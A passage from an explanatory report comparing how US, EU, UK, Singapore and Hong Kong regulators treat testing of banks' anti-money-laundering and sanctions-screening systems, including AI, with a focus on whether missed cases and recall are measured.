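The framework bases the amount and independence of testing on how much is at stake, and it rates risk by consequences rather than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a two-line rule that closes alerts may need more testing than a language model that drafts training material.

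The OCC's supervisory framework creates no duties. Its provisions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

Banks may face more pressure from examiners than from these documents. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination, including its use in sanctions screening. Examiners asked about technical limits on the models, the role of human reviewers and emergency shutdown, but did not require particular practices. A bank could answer these questions well without knowing its models' recall.

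State regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own guide to examining banks' use of AI in September 2026. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Most state-supervised banks are small, so the federal guidance on models is less relevant to them.

### New York's annual certification

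New York has the most specific US rule on automated monitoring. Part 504 of the state financial regulator's rules has applied since 2017 to state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters. These firms must test their monitoring and sanctions filtering from end to end, before and after deploying a system.

The tests must cover, where relevant, the data entering the system, transaction codes, detection logic, model validation and the final output. A thorough test should catch a fault like UBS's relabelled wires. For sanctions filters, firms must also examine the matching method and check whether the threshold suits their risks. The rule applies to the whole programme, whether it uses fixed rules, trained models or language models.

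By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the firm complied. If the firm has found something that needs material improvement, it must document the problem and its plan to fix it. This makes it harder for managers to claim they didn't know about a gap.

The regulator's original proposal, from December 2015, had two tougher provisions that the final rule dropped. One would have exposed officers to criminal penalties for false certificates. The other would have barred firms from changing their systems to avoid filing reports, or because they lacked the staff to review the alerts. That ban would have outlawed alert caps like U.S. Bank's.

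Part 504 does not explicitly require a firm to review unflagged cases, so a firm could certify its compliance without knowing whether its rules catch 20% or 80% of launderers.

### FinCEN's proposed standard

Federal rules require banks, brokers, casinos and other firms to run an anti-money-laundering programme, but FinCEN (2026) acknowledges that the rules set no standard for an effective one. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a rule proposed in April, would define an effective programme as one that the firm has established properly and maintained.

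To establish a programme, a firm would have to assess its risks, design controls to match them, arrange independent testing, train its staff and appoint a US-based compliance officer. To maintain the programme, it would have to carry out that design "in all material respects".

Neither requirement concerns the share of crime that the programme catches. A programme with a recall of 20% could count as effective if it was reasonably designed and the bank followed it. FinCEN and the examiners' manual both argue that no firm can catch everything, but a standard could allow for many misses and still rule out a recall of 20%.

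The proposal would also limit enforcement against banks. If a bank had properly established its programme, FinCEN would take action under the programme rule only over a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out, not over "isolated, technical, or immaterial" faults. The same limit would apply to significant measures by bank supervisors acting on FinCEN's behalf. It would not protect a bank whose programme was badly designed or affect criminal liability. It would not cover brokers such as Merrill Lynch, although FinCEN asked for comments on extending it to other firms.

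Supervisors would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before taking significant action against a bank, except in urgent cases (FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). FinCEN's director would then consider, among other things, whether the bank supplied highly useful information to law enforcement and whether it used tools such as AI in ways that showed its programme was effective. FinCEN also says that responsible experiments with new technology will not by themselves put a bank at greater risk of enforcement.

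The credit for AI would depend on "demonstrable outputs", which could favour systems whose successes are easy to count. In the earlier parallel-run example, a bank could report the 60 launderers whom only its new system caught and omit the 20 whom only the old one caught. FinCEN should therefore ask for both numbers.

A firm's board, an equivalent body or suitable senior managers would have to approve the written programme. FinCEN asked whether they should also have to approve detailed settings, which could include alert thresholds. Approval of those settings would have made it harder for U.S. Bank's compliance staff to keep the alert caps from the chief executive. But FinCEN also asked whether to drop the approval requirement altogether.

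The public had until 9 June to comment on FinCEN's proposed rule. The OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator had proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July. In late October, Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' rules as proposals. FinCEN plans to give firms 12 months to prepare after it issues the final rule, so the new standard is unlikely to apply before late 2027.

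### Would the proposal expose silent failures or excuse them?

FinCEN and the Treasury argue that supervisors have focused too much on paperwork and too little on serious crime. If banks could spend less on low-risk customers, they could investigate dangerous ones more thoroughly and send the police better reports. The proposal also addresses silent failures. FinCEN gives a monitoring system "failing to capture material volumes or types of transactions" as one example of a failure to carry out a programme. Firms would also have to update their risk assessments promptly when a new product or customer type significantly changed their risks.

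The limit on enforcement could encourage banks to look for missed cases by removing some of the incentive not to test, at least for faults that turn out to be minor. A bank that found and repaired a small gap would have less reason to fear a fine, but one that ignored its own test results could still face action.

Lawyers disagree about how much FinCEN's proposed rule would change. Orrick doubts that firms would run their programmes very differently, because the basic obligations would stay the same (*FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements*, 2026). Covington expects a significant change in how regulators supervise banks and enforce the rules (*FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements*, 2026). Both could be right, since a bank might keep the same programme but face fewer penalties for running it badly.

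Past cases give an idea of what the limit would excuse:

| Failure | Probable treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| TD Bank left most of its transaction volume unmonitored | A material gap, so the limit would not protect the bank |
| U.S. Bank capped alerts because it lacked staff | Inadequate resources are one of FinCEN's examples of a failure |
| American Express assessed its risks badly | Probably a design failure, which the limit does not cover |
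| Bank of America set poor thresholds | The OCC had already called this a "systemic failure" |
| UBS Financial Services lost wires from its data feed | The firm is a broker, so the limit would not apply |

The proposal would probably not have excused any of these failures. It would make more difference to smaller ones, which rarely become public.

Whether a small gap counts as material would depend on how the bank measured it. UBS's system omitted about a third of the foreign-currency wires in certain retail accounts, but presumably a far smaller share of all the firm's payments. A bank with a similar gap could call it minor by comparing it with the largest total, and FinCEN has proposed no figure for deciding whether a gap is material.

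A more serious objection is that the proposal relies heavily on warnings. FinCEN expects a bank to learn of problems from independent tests, examiners, internal reports and its own staff, and would hold the bank responsible for ignoring them. But a failure like the one at UBS produces no warning unless someone designs a test to find it.

Independent testing is therefore the most important safeguard, but the proposal could weaken it. FinCEN would require testers to use objective criteria and does not want auditors to replace the bank's judgement with their own. A tester who reviews a sample of unflagged customers must use some judgement to decide whether the bank should have reported any of them, so the bank could use FinCEN's wording to dismiss the findings. Tests that only count the payments in two databases don't have this problem.

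FinCEN might also struggle to review supervisors' plans within 30 days. Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* warns that the agency would need many more staff and more expertise.

Appel (2026) reports in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards on money laundering, and two other international bodies concluded that the US falls short in combating it. The proposal's supporters also think the present system works badly, so this criticism does not show that the proposal would make matters worse.

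On balance, the proposal would still let regulators punish large failures and would give banks less reason to hide small ones, but it would do little to make banks look for failures. FinCEN could fix this by making a random sample of unflagged cases one of the objective criteria for independent testing. Testers could then choose cases by a fixed procedure, though they would still need judgement to decide each one.

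### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, including accuracy and testing requirements, on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These duties generally do not apply to software that banks use to check for money laundering. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but does not mention money-laundering checks by banks. A bank would have to meet the requirements if it also used the system to decide who gets a loan.

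A separate anti-money-laundering regulation will apply from 10 July 2027. It allows firms to make decisions with automated systems, including AI, if those systems use only data from the firms' own customer checks and monitoring. Any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, or to increase or reduce the checks on that customer, must involve "meaningful human intervention". Customers can ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a report of suspicion.

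These conditions mainly protect customers from false alarms. If software closes an alert and the customer's account and level of checks stay the same, the firm has made none of the decisions on this list, so it could apparently let software close alerts without a human reviewer. The rule would still prevent some misses, because a person would have to be involved before software could move a launderer into a group that the firm checks less closely.

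Older guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), in force since 2021, come closer to requiring a search for missed cases. Under them, firms should review a sample drawn from all the transactions they have processed, however automated their monitoring is, and use the results to test and improve it. Unlike below-the-line testing, such a sample can include payments that the system classed as completely ordinary.

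However, the EBA did not set a sample size, so a bank can follow the guideline and learn almost nothing about the cases it misses. If one payment in a thousand were suspicious, a bank that reviewed 50 random payments would find no suspicious ones 95% of the time.

The EU has also created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt, which will directly supervise about 40 large or high-risk financial firms from 2028. The new regulation leaves the details of monitoring to guidelines that AMLA must issue by July 2026. AMLA is therefore best placed to turn the EBA's general advice on sampling into a minimum number of reviews.

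Separate EBA guidelines on sanctions screening have applied to payment firms since the end of 2025. Firms must calibrate their systems to avoid both excessive false alarms and missed matches, but the guidelines give no acceptable rate for either.

### The bunq ruling

A Dutch case shows how hard it can be for a supervisor to reject an unconventional system. The online bank bunq did not ask each new customer why they wanted an account. It relied on general assumptions about how people use its accounts and on software that analysed what customers actually did. DNB, the Dutch central bank, considered this inadequate and ordered changes.

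In October 2022, the Netherlands' highest court for business regulation, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, largely sided with bunq on this point. Dutch law specifies what a bank's customer checks must achieve but leaves the method open. DNB therefore had to show why bunq's method fell short, and the tribunal found that it had not. DNB won on some other points, including bunq's checks on where certain politically exposed customers' wealth came from.

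The tribunal decided whether bunq's approach could meet the law and whether DNB had justified its objections. It did not measure how many launderers the software missed, though some commentators treated the ruling as a victory for AI in compliance. In 2025, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million because the bank had not adequately investigated signs of possible money laundering in 2021 and 2022.

The ruling gives supervisors a practical reason to collect evidence of missed cases. If a supervisor has to prove that a bank's method is inadequate, a sample of customers the bank wrongly failed to flag is useful evidence. But under a law that does not prescribe a method, the bank does not necessarily have to produce that sample itself.

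### The United Kingdom, Singapore and Hong Kong

The UK's FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Under UK law, senior managers must approve a firm's anti-money-laundering policies, and the firm must have an independent audit of how well those policies work if its size and business justify one. In its non-binding guide to financial crime, the FCA expects firms with automated monitoring to understand what their systems can and cannot do. A firm can hardly claim to know its system's limits if it has never looked for missed cases, but the FCA does not ask for an estimate of them in the guide.

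The Bank of England's guidance on model risk is broader than the American version. It has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It covers AI models, and the regulator also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex, important systems of fixed rules. A bank that follows the guidance is therefore less likely to test its trained model carefully while ignoring the rules that feed it. The regulator also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

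Guidelines in Singapore and Hong Kong call on banks to document their monitoring thresholds and have someone validate them independently. This could lead a bank to do below-the-line testing, but a validator could also check only whether the bank gave sensible reasons for its thresholds.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed broader guidelines on AI in November 2025. They cover language models and AI agents, and include testing, human oversight and monitoring after a system goes live. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for overseeing the risks. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has encouraged banks to adopt AI for this work. In September 2024, it told them to study whether they could use AI to monitor suspicious activity, and to report back by the end of March 2025.

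### No required recall

| Regime | Testing relevant to misses | Must firms report a miss rate? | Language models | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules and guidance | Independent testing; non-binding model validation | No | Outside the model guidance; the examiners' framework covers them | The board approves a bank's programme |
| New York, Part 504 | End-to-end tests, before and after launch | No | Covered, like any other technology | The board or a senior officer certifies each year |
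| FinCEN's proposal | Independent testing of effectiveness | No | Covered; effective use can count in a bank's favour | The board, an equivalent body or senior managers |
| European Union | Guidelines call for a sample of all transactions | No | Allowed, with human intervention in some decisions | Management approves the policies |
| United Kingdom | Independent audit where appropriate; model validation at some banks | No | Covered by general rules | Senior managers |
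| Singapore | Independent validation of thresholds | No | Covered by the guidelines proposed in 2025 | The board and senior managers oversee AI risks |
| Hong Kong | Independent validation of thresholds | No | Covered by general principles on AI | The board and senior managers are accountable |

None of these regimes requires a specific level of recall for money laundering checks or sanctions screening. The EBA comes closest by advising banks to sample from all transactions, which could produce an estimate of recall if a bank reviewed enough of them.

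A minimum detection rate would be easiest to set for sanctions screening. A supervisor could require every filter to catch, say, 99% of exactly copied names and 90% of names with specified changes. It could then test the filters with a file of planted names and vary the changes from year to year.

Requiring banks to meet a minimum recall, the share of money launderers their checks catch, could backfire. The bank's own investigators would decide which sampled customers counted as misses, and each customer they cleared would raise the bank's measured recall. Outside reviewers would have less reason to be lenient, but the bank would still need tens of thousands of reviews to show that it caught 90% of its launderers. A more practical rule would set a minimum number of random reviews and require the bank to report the range of recall consistent with the results.
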